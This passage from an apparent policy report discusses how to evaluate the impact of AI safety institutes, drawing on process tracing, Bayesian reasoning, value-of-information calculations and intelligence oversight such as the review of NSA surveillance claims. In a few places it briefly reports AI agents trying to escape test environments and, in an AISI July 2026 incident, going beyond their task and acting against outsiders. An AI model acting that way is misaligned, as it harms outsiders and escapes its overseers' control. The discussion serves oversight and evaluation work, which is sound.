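| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

In a murder case, checking whether a suspect was in the town where the murder happened is a hoop test. The murderer must pass it, but so would thousands of innocent people. Checking whether the suspect was found with a recently fired gun is a smoking-gun test, which a guilty person could fail by throwing the gun away. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely get doubly decisive evidence.

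The tests can be applied to the claim that CAISI's report prompted OpenAI to repair two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The claim passes a hoop test on timing, which requires that the repair came after the report, because OpenAI says it made the repair within one business day of the report. A second hoop test requires that OpenAI had not already started the repair before the report. OpenAI's description of the flaws as "novel" suggests that it had not, but only its internal records could settle the point.

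An engineering record that cites CAISI's report as the reason for the change would be a smoking gun. OpenAI has not published one, but companies rarely release such records, so its absence does not count against the claim. TASO's *Process tracing* distinguishes unavailable evidence, which limits how confident an evaluator can be, from contrary evidence, which is a reason to revise the explanation.

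The speed of the repair is still informative. Bayes' theorem shows how much:

P(claim given evidence) = P × s ÷ [P × s + (1 − P) × f]

P is the evaluator's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, s is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, and f is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose P is 50%, and a company that took the report seriously would have a 50% chance of repairing the flaws within a day, so s is also 50%. If its staff would otherwise have made the repair on a random day in the next 100 working days, f is 1%, and confidence rises to 98%. If they had already planned to make it on one of that week's five working days, f is 20%, and confidence rises only to 71%. The result depends heavily on f, which outsiders know least about.

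Even at 98%, the claim is only that the report prompted the repair when it did. OpenAI might have found the flaws a month later. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, so a company's staff might have dismissed them too. But CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and anyone else with the product could have tried the same thing.

Process tracing works well for decisions that leave records. The Treasury's guidance mentions its use in Ghana to test whether a health campaign had influenced government policy. An auditor could use it on five or ten of an institute's repairs a year, but documenting ten repairs well would not show what happened to the other findings.

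### Natural experiments

A natural experiment compares cases with and without an agency's work when the difference arose for reasons unrelated to the risk. The ideal is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. An institute could run a small one. If it had time to examine only four of eight minor model updates in depth, it could pick the four by lottery and then pay outsiders to attack all eight.

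When models are not chosen for testing at random, selection bias is a serious problem, because the reasons for choosing a model may also affect how safe it is. Suppose testing halves the number of serious faults, but the institute tests only the most capable models, which start with 12 faults each, and not simpler ones, which have five. After testing, the capable models still have six faults each, one more than the untested models, so testing appears to do harm. Selection bias can also make an institute look more effective than it is, if the companies that volunteer their models are the careful ones.

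Comparing Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested, with its successor Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not get before release, would provide only weak evidence of AISI's effect. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so fewer people could discover its faults. Mythos 5.1 may also have inherited fixes that AISI had prompted in earlier models. Two models can also differ greatly for reasons unrelated to an institute, as did the pair for which AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to defeat safeguards.

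There are too few frontier models to measure the effect of testing by comparing tested models with untested ones. Suppose 30% of untested models suffer a serious public failure within three months of release, and testing cuts this to 15%. An evaluator would need about 120 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. At 12 frontier models a year, it would take 20 years to reach the total of 240.

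The alternative is to compare periods, and *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) covers two common designs for doing so. An interrupted time series looks for a change in a trend when a policy starts or stops. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period, which removes influences common to both groups.

AISI's 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026 is much too short to be useful in either design. If serious failures happen on average once every 30 days with AISI and twice as often without it, an evaluator would expect 0.6 failures in 17 days with AISI and 1.1 without it. The evaluator would need to see at least three failures to reject the once-in-30-days rate at the 5% level, and the chance of seeing that many would be only 11% even if the true rate had doubled.

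The period was also not a complete break, because AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, in the middle of it. American officials were testing the withheld models, so the comparison would at best be between testing by one government and testing by two. Faults in models released in September might also take months to surface. A difference-in-differences analysis would need a group of companies that had kept sharing their models, and it is unclear which companies did.

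The lack of a comparison group affects private testing programmes too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which examines one firm's programme, could not estimate how much the testing was worth because the firm had tested every part of its system.

### Near misses and other leading indicators

Aviation accidents are rare, so safety officials also study events that could have led to one. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

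The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Airlines also search flight recordings for warning signs such as landings at excessive speed. These reports and warning signs are leading indicators, meaning measures that may change before the accident rate does.

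Data on near misses are useful only if near misses and accidents have similar causes. *Accident versus near miss causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) tested this on British railways and found significant differences for only three of 21 types of cause. That is good evidence that investigators can learn about accidents from near misses.

An organisation with fewer near misses is not necessarily safer. In *Passenger-mortality risk estimates provide perspectives about airline safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. One possible reason is that careful airlines record more of what goes wrong. A target for reducing reported near misses could therefore make flying more dangerous.

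For an AI safety institute, a near miss might be an attack that got past every safeguard except the last, or an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. In AISI's July 2026 tests, agents went further and acted against outsiders, but some of their attempts failed by luck. OpenAI describes one case in which a server offered attack code to anyone online, but it never worked properly, and no real system is known to have contacted it.

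More incident data may soon be available in the United States. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Because the requirement concerns incidents, reporting would probably still be voluntary for near misses, and people may be reluctant to report near misses if a regulator could use the reports as evidence.

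An institute also has to compare the number of reports with the amount of use. If near misses rose from 100 to 150 while agents did twice as much work, the rate per unit of work would have fallen by a quarter. Nobody has yet shown for AI, as Wright and van der Schaaf did for railways, that near misses and accidents have similar causes. Until someone does, near misses can help an institute decide what to investigate, but they cannot measure how much harm it has prevented.

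### Structured expert judgement

Where data are missing, evaluators can ask experts for estimates. In an established method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every quantity. There should be a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

The organisers mix in questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. An expert whose ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten is well calibrated, while one whose ranges contain it only four times out of ten is overconfident. Very wide ranges usually contain the truth but are uninformative, so narrower ranges also raise an expert's score. Experts with better scores get more weight in the final estimate.

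For yes-or-no forecasts, organisers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at general forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to close the gap. An institute that cut this risk by a given proportion would look about eight times as valuable to the median specialist as to the median superforecaster.

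It is more useful to ask experts about a specific safeguard, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

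The difference between 1.5% and 0.4% is an estimate of prevented harm, which none of the other methods so far has provided. But it covers two policies together, and no institute could claim all of it. The same study also gives reason for caution about the experts, because most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a test suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

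No one can score an expert's forecast of what would have happened without the institute, but organisers can score the same expert on related questions whose answers become known, such as whether outside attackers will defeat a repaired safeguard within 90 days. Good scores on those questions would be a reason to give the expert's forecasts about a world without the institute more weight, though the skills may not carry over.

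### The value of information

An evaluator can also value an institute's tests by the decisions they might change. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. To estimate this for a test, the evaluator compares the expected loss from the best decision made without the test's result to the expected loss from the best decision made with it.

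Suppose a test costs £1 million and has a 5% chance of changing a company's decision to release a model. Changing the decision would avoid an expected £50 million of harm. The test's expected gross gain is therefore £2.5 million (0.05 × £50 million), and its expected net gain is £1.5 million. The test breaks even when the chance of changing the decision is 2% (£1 million ÷ £50 million).

| Chance of changing the decision | Gross gain | Net gain |
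| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | £0.5 million | −£0.5 million |
| 2% | £1 million | £0 |
| 5% | £2.5 million | £1.5 million |
| 10% | £5 million | £4 million |

The £50 million figure for avoided harm would usually have to come from expert judgement, and experts' estimates vary. The break-even chance would be 20% if the avoided harm were £5 million, and 0.2% if it were £500 million.

False alarms also reduce the net gain. If the test also had a 5% chance of delaying a safe model at a cost of £10 million, the expected cost of false alarms would be £0.5 million. The net gain would fall to £1 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 3%.

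The estimate that 5% of tests change a decision is one of the few claims about an institute's value that could be disproved within a reasonable time, because changed decisions, unlike prevented attacks, are fairly easy to observe. If the estimate is right, an institute should expect about two changed decisions in 40 tests, with a 13% chance of seeing none. If the true figure is 2%, the chance of seeing none rises to 45%. After 149 tests without a changed decision, an evaluator could reject even the break-even figure of 2% at the 5% significance level.

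A test has no value in this calculation if none of its possible results could have changed anyone's mind. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends identifying the decisions that depend on an evaluation before building it. Someone must also use the result well, and this condition is hard to meet. In June 2026, CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the restrictions on Anthropic's models, so the information may have been worth little in that decision, even if the tests were good.

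Companies also need the capacity to make repairs. *Reliability of AI Agents* argues that an evaluation has value only if it leads to a repair that would not otherwise have happened. In the firm it examined, findings arrived every two weeks for five months, but the production system changed only three times. This suggests that the firm found it harder to make repairs than to get information, although bundling many repairs into each release would produce the same pattern. If an institute found this pattern at an AI company, it might do more good by helping with repairs than by running another test.

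### The Ipsos evaluation of AISI

The British government has paid for an evaluation that could have used several of these methods. DSIT's *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study* (2024) was a contract with the research company Ipsos, running from September 2024 to March 2026. Ipsos was to set out evaluation options with their costs, then carry one out. The contract was worth £374,531.79, and the work had to cover both AISI's impact and how it operated (DSIT, 2024).

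No findings seem to have been published. DSIT's annual report came out about four months after the contract was due to end, and its account of AISI cited no evaluation. Ipsos may have delivered results that ministers use privately, or DSIT may have changed the plan after the first phase.

The contract cost about 0.6% of what AISI was due to receive in one year. By the logic of the previous section, it would have paid for itself if it had helped officials spend one year's budget 0.6% better. Publishing the results, with any secret cases removed, would let Parliament judge whether it did. No other AI safety institute seems to have a published evaluation that uses these methods.

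### Which claims each method can support

| Method | What goes in | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution analysis | A causal story, evidence for each link, rival explanations | The institute helped to strengthen a company's safeguards | The institute caused a given share of the improvement |
| Process tracing | Dated reports, engineering records, interviews | A particular report prompted a particular repair | Most of the institute's reports lead to repairs |
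| Natural experiment | Many similar models or long periods, with and without testing | Testing reduced failures by an estimated amount | Anything about a 17-day gap |
| Near misses | Incident reports and a measure of use | A type of failure deserves attention now | The institute prevented a number of accidents |
| Expert judgement | Estimates from experts with scored records | Informed people expect the harm avoided to lie within a given range | The harm avoided was a known amount |
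| Value of information | Cost of a test, chance of changing a decision, harm at stake | A test was worth its cost under stated assumptions | The test prevented harm on a particular occasion |

An institute could combine several of these methods when reporting to a treasury. For the ChatGPT Agent flaws, CAISI could use process tracing to show that its report prompted the repair, then ask a panel to estimate how long OpenAI would have taken to find the flaws alone and what an attacker might have done in the meantime. The treasury would get a documented repair and a range of estimates for the harm avoided, and it could verify the repair even if it doubted the estimates.

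## What intelligence agencies show about judging secret successes

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies". The results also inform its work with national security agencies and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Outsiders have the same trouble judging intelligence services, which work in much the same way. If MI5, Britain's domestic security service, stops a bombing, the public may never hear about it, but they will hear about a bombing it fails to stop. Similarly, AISI's July 2026 incident is public, but outsiders have no list of the faults that companies fixed because of AISI.

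An intelligence service may have to protect an informant for decades, while an AI safety institute can usually discuss a fault once the repair works. The companies it tests can also publish their own accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. However, prosecutors can put a terrorist plotter on trial, so a court may test some of the evidence in public. When an institute gets a fault repaired, there is usually no attacker to arrest, so there is less evidence that anyone would have come to harm.

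### Overseers with security clearance

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, oversees seven organisations, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025): MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, and intelligence and security units in the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. The committee chooses what to examine, and it questions ministers and agency heads. Its members routinely see highly classified material and in return are subject to the Official Secrets Act, according to Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*.

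Before Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee publishes a report, the prime minister must consider whether anything in it would harm the agencies' work. By convention the committee asks for an answer within ten days, as it did with its report on Iran (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The Institute for Government, a think tank, describes a case that took much longer. In 2017 the committee began an inquiry into Russian interference in British votes, but the report came out only after the December 2019 election. The report's conclusions, rather than any secrets in it, seem to have caused the delay.

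AISI was not one of the seven organisations, although it has since moved to the Cabinet Office. The committee would probably need a wider remit to examine AISI's confidential findings.

In the United States, large agencies have an inspector general, who works inside the agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general can read classified files and publish what secrecy rules allow. In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that phone company employees had worked inside an FBI unit from 2003 to 2008, supplying call records on request. The review was mainly about whether the FBI had followed the rules, which is easier to establish than whether the records prevented any crimes. The Commerce Department also has an inspector general, who could probably examine CAISI's unpublished tests without a new law.

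### MI5's count of disrupted plots

MI5 occasionally announces how many terrorist plots it and the police have stopped. Reuters reported one such figure in *UK has foiled 31 terror plots in the last four years* (2021). In October 2024 the total was 43 "late-stage" plots since 2017, according to ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise*. A year later, the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* gave a total of 19 since the start of 2020.

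MI5 does not seem to have published a definition of "late-stage". The term leaves out a lot of the agency's work, because its director general, Ken McCallum, separately mentioned "many hundreds of developing threats" in 2025. If officers started intervening earlier, before suspects had chosen a target, the count of late-stage plots could fall even though the public was safer.

The changing start dates also hide a trend. If MI5 used the same definition throughout, at least 24 of the plots (43 − 19) date from 2017 to 2019, which is eight or more a year, compared with about three a year since then. There may have been fewer plots, or MI5 may have caught a smaller share of them, and the count cannot show which. An AI safety institute that changed its start date between announcements could hide a similar change in its results.

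Publishing failures alongside successes would make secret successes easier to judge. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that McCallum's 2022 speech highlighted eight late-stage plots stopped since July 2021. The speech only briefly mentioned three attacks in the same period. If all 11 were comparable, MI5 and the police had stopped 73% of them. An AI safety institute could similarly report how many serious faults others later found in models it had tested.

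### The 54 cases credited to American surveillance

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed details of two surveillance programmes. Under one, the NSA collected records of nearly every call handled by certain American phone companies. The records included the numbers, time and duration of each call, but not what people said. The other, under a law known as Section 702, targeted the calls and emails of foreigners abroad.

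The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, defended both programmes before a House committee two weeks later. He testified that, "together with other intelligence", they had helped prevent potential terrorist events more than 50 times since September 2001, according to DW's *NSA* (2013). He later gave the exact number as 54. The Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* reported that these comprised 42 plots and 12 people who had given terrorists material support, and that only 13 of the 54 cases had a link to the United States.

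ProPublica's *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* reports that Alexander fairly consistently said surveillance had "contributed to our understanding" of the cases. But an NSA slideshow bearing his name credited it with foiling 54 plots or attacks, and at least six members of Congress, three television networks and President Obama made similar claims. Such claims could count a case in which someone had sent money abroad as a foiled attack.

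The total also combined the two programmes, so it did not show whether the phone records were useful. The Washington Times (2013) reported that in October 2013, under questioning from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Alexander conceded that the phone records had foiled only one plot, or perhaps two.

By then the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with five members from both parties, was investigating. Its chairman told a House committee the following February that the board had received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, watched a demonstration of the phone records system, and read secret court opinions and inspectors general's reports (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The board let the agencies check its draft account of the facts but did not show them its conclusions.

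The agencies had given the board a list of the 54 cases in which one or both programmes "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved the phone records. For each of the 12, the board asked what the records had added and whether investigators could have learned the same thing another way, such as by asking a phone company about one suspect's number. It sorted the results by the kind of value the records had provided:

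| Kind of value | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

(The numbers add up to more than 12 because some cases had several kinds of value.)

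One of the best-known cases was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA found it by intercepting emails from an unknown person in the United States to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him to New York, where he discovered he was under surveillance and abandoned the plan. The phone records later supplied a number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

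The single unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his phone number was already linked to open FBI investigations, so agents might have found him anyway.

The board could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also considered the programme illegal and voted 3–2 along party lines to recommend ending it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015).

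The two dissenters questioned the test as well as the law. Rachel Brand argued that the records were useful mainly because they would be available immediately if another large plot appeared, a benefit that past cases could not measure. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority gave too much weight to whether the records had stopped a particular attack. She thought that ruling out false leads was also valuable, and that the agencies should develop better measures of what each programme contributed.

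Brand's argument also applies to AI safety institutes, since part of their value may be having skilled testers ready for a dangerous model that nobody has built yet. But the same argument could justify almost any programme, so it needs estimates of how likely the emergency is and how much the programme would help.

In July 2014 the board reviewed the Section 702 programme and reached conclusions largely in line with the NSA's account, SecurityWeek reported. It later examined the system that replaced the bulk collection of phone records. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, writes that only two of 15 intelligence reports using that system gave the FBI new information. One of the two led to a significant investigation.

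### Scoring analysts' forecasts

Intelligence agencies also make predictions, and these are much easier to check than claims about prevented attacks. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities, ranging from 0/10 to 10/10. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

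Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened. On 50 forecasts that both checked, they agreed 90% of the time.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. In 94% of cases, they correctly judged whether the event was more likely than not. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study of political forecasting.

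The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, but too cautious, especially on difficult or important questions. A simple correction changed 75% forecasts to 90% and 90% forecasts to certainty. This reduced the typical gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own errors.

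The study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, and the 16% of forecasts without numbers because their wording was too vague. Adding either group back with neutral or partial scores raised the average Brier score only to 0.090 or 0.097, so the exclusions do not explain the good results. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of other forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy questions explained them.

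The 2014 study excluded conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely", and this limit matters more for AI safety institutes because claims about prevented harm take this form. An institute that takes credit for a repair is claiming that if it had not reported the fault, an attacker would probably have used it. Good scores on ordinary forecasts are therefore only indirect evidence that an institute is right about its own impact.

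### Reviews after a failure

Governments tend to examine intelligence agencies most closely after something goes wrong. These reviews can be very detailed, but they cover only failures, and the reviewers already know the outcome.

The attacks of September 2001 are an example. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid. This was Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, calling from San Diego, but the NSA did not have his number. Officials later argued that the phone records programme would have revealed where he was and might have helped to prevent the attacks. The oversight board disagreed and blamed the failure mainly on agencies not sharing information, because the CIA had known about Mihdhar and his American visa by early 2000 and had not told the FBI.

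Both sides in this argument knew which of the NSA's many intercepted calls had mattered, something nobody knew in 2000. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

Suppose an institute's testers record 200 ambiguous warning signs a year, and each takes one person two weeks to investigate. Investigating all 200 would take that person almost eight years. If one of the signs turns out to have preceded a serious incident, a reviewer may still think the testers should obviously have investigated it.

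Reviews can also make an agency overcorrect. Mandel and Barnes mention "accountability ping-pong", in which agencies tolerate more false alarms after being criticised for missing a threat, and more misses after being criticised for false alarms. An institute blamed for overlooking a dangerous ability might similarly start calling every new model dangerous.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers would reduce the bias. For the July incident, AISI could take the logs from the ten runs in which agents went beyond their task, cut them off just before that point, and show them to reviewers mixed with similar extracts from the other 112 runs. If reviewers could not tell which runs were about to go wrong, it would be unfair to blame staff who were watching at the time for missing the signs, though still fair to ask why AISI had no live monitoring.

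### What AI safety institutes could borrow

A reviewer with security clearance could check an institute's confidential findings, as the oversight board did for the NSA. The board saved effort by starting with the cases that the agencies had put forward as successes. If an institute's own best examples are weak, the reviewer has little reason to look further. The reviewer would still need a random sample to find out how typical any strong examples are.

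Suppose an institute says that 80% of its 200 confidential findings told a company something new. A reviewer picks 30 at random and can confirm this for only 15. The reviewer could probably confirm between a third and two-thirds of all 200, so the institute's claim looks too high. The reviewer could publish that result without describing any of the faults.

This need not take a large organisation. The board had a full-time chairman, four part-time members and two permanent staff when it studied the phone records, although Cook complained that the study delayed its other work. A body reviewing AI tests would also need someone who understands the test logs.

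An institute could also write down predictions when it tests a model, seal them and have the reviewer open them a year later. To prove that it had not edited them, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the file at the start. This is a short code calculated from the text, which would be different if even one word changed. The file should also contain some random characters, so that outsiders can't guess likely predictions and check whether the codes match. The institute would have to reveal every prediction, because if it sealed 40 and opened only the 20 that had come true, it would appear to have been right every time.

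Forecasting tournaments show that scoring predictions on a large scale is practical. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. People who forecast well tended to keep doing so, which suggests that an institute could learn whose predictions to trust.

Unlike most intelligence analysts, an institute can change the outcomes it predicts. Mandel and Barnes point out that analysts do not act on their own forecasts, whereas doctors treat their patients and may never learn whether a gloomy prognosis was right. An institute faces the same problem as the doctor. If it predicts that criminals will exploit a fault and the company then repairs it, the prediction will look wrong because the warning worked. It is better to seal predictions that the institute's reports are unlikely to affect, such as when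 an open-weight model will match a closed one at hacking.

Delayed publication would suit AI safety institutes better than intelligence services, because companies replace their models quickly. An institute could publish each finding a year after reporting it unless someone showed that the details were still dangerous. Some details would be, since the same attack may work on several generations of models, and instructions for making a biological weapon remain dangerous after the model is replaced.

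The oversight board encouraged judges on the secret court that approves American surveillance to write opinions with publication in mind. It suggested keeping sensitive facts apart from the legal reasoning, because removing secrets afterwards is harder. Testers could do the same by writing a short public summary and a separate technical annex.

Someone other than the institute or the company should decide what stays secret. Britain has a precedent for this. In March 2026, the Intelligence and Security Committee considered and approved a proposed redaction in one of the government documents that the House of Commons had demanded (*Press Notice*, 2026).

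### Whether the agency would capture its reviewer

In a closed review, the reviewer may come to depend on the agency, which controls the files, gives the briefings and employs most of the people who understand the subject. If the reviewer becomes too trusting, outsiders cannot tell, because they cannot see the evidence.

Britain's experience gives some support to this worry. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained that, because the Cabinet Office controls its staff and money, it has had to "sit within, and be beholden to" a body it partly oversees. In December 2025, the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) reported that the problem had become critical. The Cabinet Office has agreed to the extra resources the committee wanted, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). That should help,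 but the committee would still depend on the department for its money. AISI now belongs to the same department, so a reviewer based there would have the same problem.

The American case supports both sides. The phone records programme had run under court orders for seven years before Snowden's leak. At least 15 judges had approved it and officials had briefed Congress, but the judges' job was to rule on its legality. The public learned how little it had achieved only after the leak. But the board that exposed this was part of the executive branch and relied on the agencies' cooperation, so closed reviewers can evidently reach unwelcome conclusions, at least when the public already knows enough to ask questions.

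Parliament could reduce the risk for AISI by appointing the reviewer for a single fixed term and paying for the work from its own budget. The reviewer should choose which files to read, and ministers should have a fixed number of days to object to publication on security grounds. If there are several reviewers, they should be able to publish dissents, as Brand and Cook did. Sealed predictions would add another check, because once they are opened, anyone can score those with clear outcomes without trusting the reviewer.
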